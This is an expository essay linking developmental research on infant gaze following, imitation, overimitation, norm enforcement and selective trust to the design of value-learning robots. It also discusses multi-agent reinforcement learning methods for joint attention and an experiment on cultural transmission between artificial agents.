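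Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied in *For the record* that the statistics were too lenient. The infants followed gaze reliably only after eye contact when judged by the two-tailed tests that most such studies use, which was the original result. They also objected that every infant had seen every condition, so eye contact in one video might have affected responses to the next. Infants looked at the woman's face for at least a quarter of a second less when she gave no cue, and so were more likely to miss her turning. They also argued that "attention" explains nothing unless someone defines it and measures it separately.

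A later experiment addressed the objection about mixed conditions by showing each of 94 six-month-olds only one condition. Infants again followed gaze even when the adult gave no sign of wanting to communicate. In support of the opposing view, *Learning Process of Gaze Following* cites a replication of Senju and Csibra's finding with infants in Vanuatu, which makes it unlikely that the effect depends on Western parenting. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* offers another explanation, in which the infant's bodily arousal matters. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found few studies that compared gaze directly with other attention-grabbing cues, and their results were inconsistent.

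Byers-Heinlein and colleagues ran the largest study to use Senju and Csibra's task, testing 93 infants aged 6 to 9 months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months in 11 laboratories across eight countries. Infants in both age groups followed gaze about equally well whether they were growing up with one language or two, and the older ones were faster and more accurate. This is good evidence that the task works. But the study compared language backgrounds rather than types of signal, so it doesn't settle whether eye contact has a special meaning.

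On balance, eye contact makes gaze following more likely, but infants don't need it. It is unclear whether they take eye contact as a sign that someone is about to teach them or are just more alert after it. Engineers therefore can't assume that a drive to respond to eye contact will be enough for a robot to recognise teaching. The infants in these experiments also responded to a recording of a woman looking into a camera, so a robot that responded the same way would accept lessons from anyone who looked into the camera on television.

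### What a lesson leaves out

Even a real lesson can mislead a child who trusts it too much. In a 2011 study, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a new toy with several hidden functions, including a squeaker, a light and a mirror. For some children, an experimenter who seemed to know the toy said she would show them how it worked, then made it squeak. Other children saw her make it squeak by accident, saw her break off right after the demonstration, or saw no demonstration. Children given the full lesson played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions than the others did.

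Their behaviour was reasonable given what they had seen. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak, and that a helpful teacher who knew of another function would show it nine times out of ten. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the chance of another function falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If the experimenter squeaks the toy by accident, the child's estimate of the chance that it does anything else should stay at 50%. The taught children went wrong because their teacher hadn't shown them everything the toy did, and they had no reason to suspect this.

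Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can make a machine reason about teachers in this way, and the machine may then draw the same false conclusion. For example, an owner might show a household robot how to load the dishwasher, using the everyday plates. If the robot assumes that she has shown it everything important, it may infer that the crystal glasses need no special treatment, when she just didn't think of them or was in a hurry. People leave out much of what they value because they take it for granted, so this error would affect the norms that a designer can't list in advance.

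Bonawitz's experiment also suggests a partial remedy. Children explored more when the experimenter broke off the demonstration, because they took the interruption as a sign that there was more to find. A robot could likewise treat a demonstration as good evidence that what it saw matters but weak evidence about everything else, especially when the teacher is busy or new to the task.

### Gaze following as a learned habit

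The theory of natural pedagogy assumes that evolution prepared infants for communication. Several researchers have built models in which gaze following develops from simpler components, and these models can help engineers decide what to build into an agent.

Jochen Triesch and colleagues published a reinforcement-learning model of gaze following in 2006. Its main idea, as Szufnarowska and colleagues explain, is that infants learn that a caregiver's gaze predicts where interesting sights will occur. The simulated infant gets reward for looking at interesting things, gets bored with whatever it has looked at for a while, and has a caregiver who tends to look at things the infant would enjoy. For example, in a room with ten places to look, only one of them interesting at any time, an infant who looked at random would find the interesting place 10% of the time. If the caregiver looked at it 70%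 of the time, an infant who copied her gaze would find it 70% of the time, and ordinary reward learning would strengthen the habit. When Triesch and colleagues varied how rewarding the simulated infant found faces, to imitate autism and Williams syndrome (a genetic condition that makes children unusually drawn to people), gaze following developed late or poorly.

Yukie Nagai and colleagues did something similar with a physical robot in 2003. The robot looked at a caregiver's face, turned towards anything eye-catching, and recorded which head turn went with which view of the face. It got no feedback on whether it had found the object the caregiver was looking at. It often found the wrong one, but the wrong objects were scattered across many directions, while the right ones were consistently in the direction of the caregiver's gaze. The errors therefore tended to cancel out over many trials,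 and the robot learned to look at what the caregiver was looking at.

In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues described a model that learns from video to judge where a person is looking. The model has a built-in ability to detect when something moving reaches a stationary object and sets it in motion. In everyday scenes, the moving thing is usually a hand. People generally look at an object as they take hold of it, so each such event provides an image of a face paired with its gaze direction. With enough of these pairs, the model can estimate gaze direction when no hand is moving.

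These models show that gaze following does not have to be innate, but not that infants learn it this way. Some findings don't fit easily with the idea that it is purely learned. Szufnarowska and colleagues note that the infants in their study didn't follow a bare head turn, although six months of experience should have taught them what head turns predict. Byers-Heinlein and colleagues describe a study in which the sighted infants of blind parents followed a sighted adult's gaze about as well as other infants did, despite less experience of gaze as a cue. Those infants presumably knew sighted people too, so they could have learned from fewer examples. All three models also have something built in, such as a preference for interesting sights or a detector for hands at work, and rely on people looking at what they are doing.

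A learned habit also depends on whatever rewarded it. The infant in Triesch's model follows gaze because doing so leads to interesting sights, so it would have little reason to follow a caregiver's worried glance at an electrical socket. An agent meant to learn values also needs to follow glances at dull things. A designer could encourage this by rewarding joint attention directly.

### A reward for matching attention

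Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, built such a reward for artificial agents in small grid worlds. In place of gaze, each agent has an attention map, in which its neural network gives every square of the grid a positive weight for how much that square will influence the agent's next action. The weights add up to one, so an agent that attends more to one square has to attend less to others. The network chooses the weights partly from its memory of what has happened so far, which allows attention to follow the agent's goals.

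The reward penalises differences between the agents' maps. For two maps A and B, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(A, B) = ½ Σ A(x) log[A(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ B(x) log[B(x)/M(x)]

The sums run over all squares x, and M is the average of the two maps. The divergence is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they differ. With only two squares, one with a stag and one with berries, the divergence is about 0.37 if one agent puts 90% of its attention on the stag and the other puts 10% there. It falls to about 0.01 if the second agent changes to 80% on the stag.

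Training adds up the divergences over all pairs of agents, makes the total negative and calls it r_JA. At each step an agent then receives

r + β r_JA

where r is its reward from the task and β sets how much joint attention counts. Lee and colleagues started with β at zero, because untrained agents attend to things more or less at random, and raised it gradually. Since the penalty is only part of the reward, an agent can look away from its partners when the task makes that worthwhile.

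They tried the method on three tasks that require coordination:

- In a meeting task, agents had to gather at the same landmark.
- In a coin task, they had to collect the same coin that the others were collecting.
- In a hunting task, an agent could pick berries alone for one point, or two agents could catch a stag together for five points each.

The joint-attention reward helped most in the hunt. Agents trained by the other methods only picked berries, while those with the reward learned to attend to the stag at the same moment and catch it. The reward also improved coordination in the meeting task but made no difference in the coin task, where agents did well enough by going for the nearest coin. Some of the gains came from the attention network, which outperformed MADDPG (a standard method that trains agents with a shared evaluator) even without the extra reward.

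When the experimenters removed all the stags, the stag hunters did worse than the other agents, because the others had learned to ignore stags and concentrate on berries. Shared attention had helped the stag hunters find a strategy that needed two agents, but it had not made them better in general.

Another task is closer to a child learning from a parent. An agent had to complete six steps in a fixed order, starting with a key and a door, then a ball and a box, before it could finish at a goal square. Lee and colleagues put two untrained agents into this world with one that had already mastered it. The novices learned faster than they did without an expert, and faster still with the joint-attention reward, although each could have done the task alone. The expert's attention evidently helped show them which objects mattered.

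The method needs direct access to every agent's attention map during training. A person has no such map, so a robot would have to estimate human attention from head movements, eyes and gestures, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work. Matching maps also differs from joint attention as psychologists define it, because an agent can earn the reward without being aware of what its partner is attending to.

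### Tying attention to objects

The formula has no term for what the agents are looking at. The divergence is zero whether two agents stare at the same blank square or watch the same stag. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that agents trained together could turn an arbitrary spot into a signal that only they understand. Lee and colleagues could not have detected this from their scores, because they tested agents only with their training partners. Their sample maps show agents attending to sensible things such as the stag, so the blank square is a loophole in the reward that nobody observed agents using in those experiments.

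Benintendi and colleagues tested agents with partners they had not trained with, a method called cross-play. Their simplest game has five cards. Two players can point at cards for seven steps, and then each privately picks one. They score 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise, so guessing averages 0.2. A pair that trains together can settle on "always pick green" and score perfectly. But if one of them plays with someone from a pair that settled on purple, they will score 0.

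Their method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), has three parts:

1. During training, each agent sees the cards in its own random order and with its own random colours, so a rule such as "pick green" no longer works. This technique, called other-play, was already in use.
2. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as part of what it sees.
3. An extra training term rewards each agent for directing its attention to the objects its partner is about to attend to. Only objects on a list of relevant ones count.

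The extra term, which training reduces, is proportional to −Σ q(e) log p(e), summed over the relevant objects e. p(e) is the share of the agent's attention to objects that goes to e, and q(e) is larger the sooner the partner will attend to e. With the setting used for the card game, a card that the partner is looking at now has a weight of 1, and one that it will look at in three steps has a weight of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If those are the only two, the term is smallest when the agent gives them 58% and 42% of its attention to objects. Because the sum includes only relevant objects, two agents don't reduce the term by staring at the same patch of background.

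Benintendi and colleagues also used a foraging game in which two agents must pick up each apple together, and a cooking game in which only one agent can see the recipe. The table compares MATE with ordinary training, in which agents practise with copies of themselves.

| Game | Ordinary training, usual partner | Ordinary training, new partner | MATE, usual partner | MATE, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
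| Cards | solved | chance | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

MATE agents lost little performance when they met a new partner. In the cooking game, they did worse than ordinary agents when each played with its usual partners, so they traded some performance for being easier to work with. Their lead with new partners is also less certain in that game, because the best rival method, which encourages agents to act more randomly during training, scored 125.3 with an uncertainty of about 14 points. The two cooks' views overlapped on only about 262 of 400 steps, which limited how much shared attention could help.

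Benintendi and colleagues found that agents trained on the card game with Lee and colleagues' reward scored perfectly with their usual partners but at chance with new ones, however heavily the reward was weighted. They also removed the parts of MATE one at a time. Agents scored at chance if they received each other's attention maps but had no object term, or if they had the object term but could not see their partner's attention. Without the random orders and colours, pairs went back to private rules that failed with strangers. Attention therefore helped agents play with strangers only when they could see it and had learned to direct it at objects.

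An agent with caregiver-directed drives that trains with only one caregiver could develop a private routine with that person. Both might look contented, and the agent would score well on any measure of agreement, without having learned anything about what the caregiver values. Testing the agent with people it has never met would help to reveal the problem. So far Benintendi and colleagues have tested MATE only with artificial partners, and they say it is still an open question whether the attention signal would be useful to humans.

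MATE also needs a detector for relevant objects during training, so the designer must decide beforehand what is worth attending to. This is easy in the games, where only the cards, the apples or the kitchen items matter. For a real kitchen, the designer would probably list pans and ingredients, and the object term would then not reward a robot for following a cook's alarmed glance at a toddler reaching for the stove.

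## Imitation and the learning of norms in children

When the girl's father pats the toy dog, she may pat it too. To copy him, she has to turn the sight of his movement into commands for her own muscles. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. Hand movements are easier to copy than facial ones, because a baby can see her own hands but needs a mirror to see her face. If newborns can copy facial movements, people must be born with some link between seeing an action and doing it, and an engineer might have to build a similar link into a robot. Otherwise, infants probably learn the link.

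### Whether newborns imitate

Most scientists used to think imitation began at about nine months, according to Science News' *Researchers face off over whether newborns are really copycats*. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths, pushed out their lips or moved their fingers. Their first experiment had only six babies. They proposed that newborns represent an action in a form not tied to sight or touch, and adjust their own movements until they match it.

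Babies stick out their tongues even when they aren't imitating anyone. Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, explain that Meltzoff and Moore therefore counted babies as imitating a gesture only if they made it more often after seeing it than after seeing a different gesture. Without this comparison, an experimenter might mistake excitement for imitation, because four-week-olds also stick out their tongues more when they see flashing lights or hear music. In two of Meltzoff and Moore's studies, babies who watched an adult open her mouth counted as imitating her even though they stuck out their tongues more often than they opened their mouths, because they opened their mouths more, or for longer, than babies who watched something else.

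The largest test, *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016), used many more comparisons. The team recruited 106 infants and visited them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. At each visit, they presented eleven displays for a minute each: four faces (tongue out, mouth open, happy, sad), two hand movements, three sounds such as "mmm", and two objects that moved like a tongue or a mouth. In the main analysis, which covered 64 infants, none of the nine gestures was more frequent in response to its own display than to all ten others. Infants stuck out their tongues more at the tongue display than at seven of the others, but no more than they did at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

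The same data show how a smaller study could have found imitation. Comparing the tongue display only with the open mouth, as many earlier experimenters did, would have given a significant effect at 1 week and at 9 weeks. With the happy face as the comparison, the effect disappeared at every age.

Meltzoff and twelve other researchers (2018) disputed this conclusion in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, which lists eleven flaws in the study's design. Some are serious. The study tested whether infants would copy an "ee" sound, which newborns cannot make. No infant saw a gesture for more than 30 seconds in total. In an earlier review, only 31% of studies with 40 seconds or less had found imitation, compared with all of those with at least 60 seconds. Some infants were also drowsy when they were tested.

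Meltzoff and colleagues then reanalysed the data, comparing infants' responses to the tongue display with their average response to the other ten displays. At all four ages, infants stuck out their tongues more at the tongue display, by 0.32, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers argued that requiring a gesture to pass all ten comparisons was too strict, since a real effect would fail some by chance.

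That objection is fair, but comparing against the average can also mislead. Suppose babies stick out their tongues five times a minute at any silent, moving face and twice a minute at everything else. Three of the ten comparison displays were silent faces, so the average for the ten would be 2.9. The rate for the tongue display would be five, well above that average, even if no baby imitated anything. The results roughly fit this pattern, although it doesn't explain why faces making sounds had less effect than silent ones. The abstract of *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the reanalysis statistically liberal and notes that Meltzoff and colleagues chose it after the fact.

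### Where the dispute stands

*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined the whole literature, 336 effects from 33 groups of newborns, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). Results varied greatly between studies, which weakens this otherwise good evidence for imitation. Which laboratory ran the study explained the variation, with six of sixteen research groups consistently finding imitation and the others not. None of thirteen features of method explained it, including how long the babies watched and how the experimenters supported them. Small, imprecise studies also reported the largest effects, which usually happens when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished.

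Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. The laboratories that find imitation may do something important that nobody has written down. Or newborns may not imitate, and the positive results may come from flexible methods and selective reporting. Both sides have a stake in the answer. The teams behind the meta-analysis and the 2016 study overlap heavily, and many of their critics built their careers on positive findings. Davis and colleagues recommend a joint experiment with a neutral referee.

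Newer positive results have not settled the matter. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 babies up to three days old copied a tongue movement, a head tilt and finger gestures. They suggest that other teams failed to find imitation because those teams tested babies after the first week. But the experimenter had no fixed rule for when to stop showing a gesture, and the average time ranged from about 190 seconds for the head tilt to about 360 seconds for three raised fingers. Davis and colleagues point out that an experimenter could unconsciously carry on until the baby happened to match. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns within 72 hours of birth, with scorers who did not know which gesture each baby had seen. They found that the babies matched the tongue gesture but not the open mouth.

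Tongue protrusion is also the only gesture that Lodder, Rotteveel and van Elk (2014), in *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, found newborns to imitate consistently across earlier studies. If newborns match just one movement, and make the same movement in response to music, a general ability to imitate is an unlikely explanation. Current evidence does not justify building such an ability into a machine on the grounds that babies have one.

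Infants could learn to imitate instead. Michon, Zamorano-Abramson and Aboitiz (2022) point out in *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* that mothers copy their babies more than babies copy their mothers. A baby who opens her mouth and then sees her mother do the same can connect the feeling of the movement with the sight of it. After many repetitions, the sight alone could prompt the movement. Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may not begin until six to eight months, which would leave plenty of time for this learning. A robot could learn the same way if a person copied its movements. It would need an interest in faces and a patient caregiver, but not a built-in mapping between human body parts and its own.

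### Selective copying

Children imitate by their second year, and what they choose to copy matters for value learning. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light box by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do it with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders. When the infants got the box, 69% of the first group pressed it with their heads, compared with 21% of the second.

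Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants copy rationally. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason for it, but if her hands are full, she has no better option. If that is right, infants are already doing something like inverse reinforcement learning, because they consider the constraints on a person's behaviour when they infer her aims from it.

Later researchers proposed simpler explanations. Markus Paulus and colleagues noted in 2011 that infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward safely. The adult with free hands also had her hands on the table, so infants could match her whole posture, but not that of the adult in the blanket. Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracted infants from the adult's head movement. The difference between the two groups may therefore have little to do with infants' reasoning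 about the adult's choices.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy actions that they could work out are useless. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing because a barrier lay underneath, and then got the reward by putting the stick into a hole at the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they tended to skip the first step. The children copied both steps with either box. Psychologists call this copying of unnecessary steps overimitation. As Davis and colleagues note, other great apes usually copy the result of an action rather than its exact steps, especially when some of the steps seem pointless.

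One explanation is that children misunderstand what causes what. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) tried to stop three- to five-year-olds from overimitating. They first trained the children to spot an adult's unnecessary steps, and praised them for it. The children then watched an adult open new puzzle boxes and copied the unnecessary steps anyway, even when the experimenter told them not to, and when they thought the experiment was over and were just checking that a toy was in its box. Copying fell only when the unnecessary step involved a part with no physical connection to the rest. Lyons and his colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary, and that instructions do little to correct this belief.

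Another explanation is that children copy to get on with people. In 2011 Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank showed preschool children two adults, one who included useless steps and one who left them out. Children copied the useless steps more if the adult who performed them was still in the room. A mistaken belief about the box should not depend on who is in the room, so the wish to get on with people has some effect. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the children in Lyons's experiment kept copying after they thought the test had ended.

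A third possibility is that children see the useless step as part of "how it is done". In a 2012 experiment by Ben Kenward, 48 children aged three and five watched an adult do a task that included an unnecessary step. A puppet then did the task and left the step out. Most of the children protested, even after they could see that the puppet had reached the goal, so a mistaken causal belief can't easily explain the protest.

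All three explanations may be partly right, since a child facing an unfamiliar box has little idea which applies. Many useful practices look pointless to a newcomer. A child who knew nothing about germs and skipped every step that had no visible effect would stop washing her hands before meals. Copying everything takes her a few extra seconds on a puzzle box and may protect her in other situations.

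### From copying to enforcing

The most important step in learning values is from habit to norm, a rule about what people ought to do. A child who copies an action has acquired a habit. She is treating it as a norm if she also objects when somebody else does it differently, as children did with the puppet in Kenward's experiment.

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied this step with invented games. An experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. After the children had played it, a puppet asked to join in and broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages objected, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it broke the rules. Three-year-olds were more explicit, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" The puppet's mistakes did not harm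 the children, and they gained nothing obvious by correcting it.

In that experiment an adult had taught the game, but Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) ran one without teaching. Three-year-olds saw an adult do something once with some unfamiliar objects, without any sign in her words or manner that it was the right thing to do. When a puppet then used the objects differently, many children protested. Schmidt and colleagues called the children "promiscuous normativists" because they inferred a rule for everyone from one person's single action.

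Learning norms by imitation is very efficient. Three-year-olds can pick up norms that no adult has ever put into words, and these are the norms a designer would find hard to list. But the same readiness to learn would also lead children to treat an adult's passing whim as a rule.

### Is there an innate system for norms?

Children enforce norms so early that some researchers think evolution built a system for the purpose. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes the leading version, which the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. It has two inherited parts:

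1. An acquisition mechanism notices signs that a norm exists, works out what it requires, and passes the rule on.
2. An execution mechanism stores the rule, motivates the person to follow it for its own sake, and motivates her to punish people who break it.

On this view, people learn the rules from their culture, using genetically inherited mechanisms for learning and following norms. Its supporters argue that every known society has norms, that norms matter greatly for survival and cooperation, that children follow and enforce them early without being taught to, and that people obey them even when nobody will reward them.

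Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, sympathises with this view and clarifies the last point. A driver who keeps to 55 miles per hour only to avoid a fine will speed up on an empty road, whereas one who has internalised the norm keeps to it without that incentive. Kelly thinks the motivation in a norm system could come from another source, such as children's drive to imitate. He easily sees how this drive could lead people to comply with norms, but finds it harder to see how it could lead them to punish others. The behaviour of the three-year-olds who corrected the puppet therefore needs some further explanation.

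Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks none of the four arguments shows that the machinery is inherited. Societies face similar problems and could have arrived at norms independently. An important ability need not have an inherited mechanism of its own, since reading is important and people invented it too recently for evolution to have produced one. Early development would be good evidence only if children showed an ability before they had enough experience to learn it, and they have a lot of relevant experience. For example, Western parents bring up fairness when they look at a picture book with their children and explain why someone deserves help.

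Her own account has two layers. The first consists of general learning processes that humans share with many other animals. A toddler who gets a hug for giving away a toy gives more often. After enough repetition, giving becomes pleasant even without the hug, which would explain how norms are internalised. Early enforcement could be just as simple, because people and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. A child who sees someone behave unusually feels uncomfortable and becomes less friendly, which the other person experiences as punishment even though the child does not intend it.

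The second layer is what Heyes calls a cognitive gadget, a way of thinking that children build up from what other people say and do, much as they learn to read. Adults constantly comment on what is allowed, rude or unfair. From these comments, children learn particular rules, the idea of a rule, and related feelings such as guilt and indignation. Genes contribute a "starter kit" that includes a bias towards faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards. This kit helps with all learning from other people, and nothing in it is specific to norms.

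Heyes's best evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group usually listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons such as "that's not allowed". Similarly, adults surveyed in 30 European countries tended to think behaviour such as paying cash to avoid tax was more justifiable if they thought it was common. In an experiment, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a stagnar, and their idea of a normal stagnar blended the average length with the length that worked best. Heyes argues that frequency alone should not have so much influence on a system dedicated to processing rules.

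This evidence weakens the case for a dedicated system but does not refute it. How often people do something is a useful clue to whether their group approves of it, so a norm system that relies on this clue might have evolved. Heyes replies that nativists would have to say when such errors were useful to our ancestors and show that people make them in those conditions today.

The puppet experiments also pose a problem for Heyes's account. In Rakoczy's study, the puppet's action was equally unfamiliar in both conditions, yet children objected more when it broke the rules of a game. The children in Schmidt's study had seen the adult's action only once, so it had little time to become familiar. Discomfort at the unfamiliar can't explain either result alone. Heyes could answer that three-year-olds have already heard thousands of remarks about how things are done and have begun to build the gadget.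 Studies of children who hear very different amounts of such talk would help test this.

If Sripada and Stich are right, engineers have to design a norm system before a robot can use what people show it. If Heyes is right, a few general social drives and a good learning system might be all they have to build in, but the robot would also need years of people explaining, correcting and gossiping around it.

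### Helpers and hinderers

Children might also have an innate preference for good behaviour itself. *Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025) describes a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues that seemed to show this preference in infants. The infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, all twelve 6-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper.

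Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment with a common procedure in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and could use the data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw a character being helped and hindered, 49.3% chose the helper. Others saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object, and 55.9% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

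A preference as strong as the one in the original study would almost certainly have shown up in a sample this large. The real preference in this task must be much weaker than Hamlin's team estimated, absent, or slower to develop. Lucca's team tested only the hill scene, so infants might still prefer helpers in other scenes. Even the positive results did not require a moral sense, since Heyes cites evidence from brain recordings and computer models that ordinary learning about what is pleasant to approach could produce them.

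For now, it would be unwise to assume that children's learning depends on an inborn preference for kindness that would counteract bad examples. A designer who gives a machine only drives to watch and copy people should not expect it to develop such a preference on its own.

### Selective trust and its limits

Children have some protection against bad models because they prefer to learn from people who have been right before, which psychologists call selective trust. In a 2004 experiment by Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris, three- and four-year-olds watched two adults name familiar objects. One adult named them correctly, while the other made mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who had noticed which adult made the mistakes mostly accepted the other adult's name. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues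 (2010) found an early form of this in 14-month-olds, who were more likely to copy the forehead trick from an adult who used everyday objects properly than from one who misused them, for example by putting a shoe on her hand.

Young children keep score crudely. Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied how often each adult was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult even when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds managed it only when one of the adults had made no mistakes at all. A machine could do much better by counting. If the two adults disagree about a question with two possible answers, and each is as accurate as before, the chance that the better one is right is

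(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 90%.

Children's affection for an adult can also outweigh evidence that the adult is unreliable. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris (2009) tested whether children aged three, four and five would trust a teacher from their own preschool or a stranger. At first, all three age groups trusted their own teacher. After she misnamed familiar objects, the five-year-olds largely switched to the stranger, but the three-year-olds kept trusting her. Minsky's rule, which lets only attachment figures change a child's goals, would stop strangers from changing them but would not protect the child from a familiar adult who was wrong.

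Three-year-olds also find it hard to disbelieve what people tell them. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010) had an adult tell children that a sticker was under one cup when it was always under the other. Many three-year-olds went on believing her trial after trial. When she marked the wrong cup with an arrow instead of speaking, they soon learned to look under the other one.

Status can mislead children as well. Heyes reviews evidence that children tend to copy people whom others are watching. She suspects that, up to about the age of five, they do this mainly because such people are easier to notice. If so, children would be more likely to copy a confident, noisy person, whether or not that person deserved it.

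Selective trust has a deeper limit when children are learning values. The children in these experiments could tell who was unreliable because they already knew what a ball was, but they have no such knowledge to check what they are told about whether it is acceptable to mock a neighbour or hit a dog. A parent who names every object correctly and treats people badly would pass every test of selective trust that these psychologists used. A machine that weighted its teachers by accuracy on checkable facts would also fail to detect a teacher's bad values, however precisely it measured that accuracy.

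### What a copying machine inherits

Artificial agents that learn by copying experts will pick up useless steps. A kitchen robot might tap the spoon twice on the rim of the pan because the cook always does. It could test whether the soup turns out the same without the tap, and if overimitation is just a causal mistake, that test would be enough to fix it. But if the tap were a blessing, or the cook's way of telling her deaf husband that dinner was ready, the robot would have to find out whether anybody minded when it left the tap out.

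Bad habits would be harder to remove, since they often achieve something. A driver who tailgates may well arrive sooner, so a robot that checked how each copied step affected journey time would keep tailgating. Repetition could also make the habit last. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who learned to stand whenever an adult entered the room, and who would have found it hard to stop even if told to.

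The most serious inherited error is inferring what people should do from what they commonly do. Suppose a robot in an office sees 19 out of 20 people leave confidential papers on the printer. If it treats common behaviour as right, it will leave papers there too, and if it behaves like Schmidt's three-year-olds, it may start correcting the one person who takes hers away. Heyes counts behaviour as complying with a norm only if it fits what the group rewards, punishes or says people should do. This suggests that the robot should keep a separate record of how people react and what they say when someone leaves papers behind. An angry email from someone whose salary details were left on the printer would be better evidence of the norm than the behaviour of the 19 people who leave papers there.

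## Artificial agents trained to watch and follow an expert

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent in a simulated world to notice an expert, learn from what it does, and remember this after the expert has left. The team built in one small social bias and left the rest to ordinary reward learning. They then removed the components one at a time to see which ones the agent needed.

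### A hidden order of coloured spheres

The agent moves around a square landscape with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses a point for each one out of order. The order is a loop that can be followed in either direction. It changes from task to task, and nobody tells the agent the order. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct loop is 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

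Often a second player, a scripted bot, visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent gets no reward for staying near the bot or copying it, so it will learn to follow only if following helps it find the right spheres. The agent also receives its recent reward as an input, so it can detect when it has just entered a wrong sphere.

### The attention loss and expert dropout

The social bias is an extra training term called the attention loss. At every step, the agent's network has to predict from its memory where the other player is, and training reduces the error

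|x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|

Here x, y and z give the other player's true position relative to the agent, and the hats mark the predictions. If the bot is 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and the network predicts 3 metres ahead and 0 metres to the left, the loss is 2. When the agent is alone, the loss is zero. Only training requires the true position, so the finished agent has to find other players with its ordinary sensor.

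The loss only makes the network keep track of the bot, much as CONSPEC only turns a baby's eyes towards a face. It does not reward the agent for approaching the bot, or for attending to what the bot attends to, as a joint-attention reward does.

An agent that always sees the bot can score well by following it, without remembering anything. The team therefore used expert dropout, which makes the bot disappear and reappear at random during an episode. While the bot is gone, the agent keeps scoring only if it remembers the order or can work it out.

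### Measuring what the agent learned from the expert

The team measured learning from the expert with a cultural transmission score:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's own score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode (A_full), leaves halfway through (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). Suppose the expert scores 20:

- An agent that ignores the expert and scores 12 every time has a CT of 0.
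- An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 with the expert, 10 if it leaves halfway and 0 alone, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.
- An agent that follows perfectly and remembers everything scores 20, 20 and 0, so its CT is 1.

Values in between are harder to interpret because an agent that follows and remembers imperfectly can get the same CT as a perfect follower with no memory.

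In a small, flat world with four spheres, training went through four phases:

1. The agent learned to move and explored, with little improvement in its score.
2. It learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the order while the bot was away, and CT approached 1.
4. It learned to manage without the bot, so CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising.

By the fourth phase, the agent was trying different orders for visiting the spheres and using its rewards to identify the right one. It then took a more efficient route than the bot, which always walked through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without a bot never learned to experiment like this. Following an expert apparently gave the agent enough early success to learn a better method of its own.

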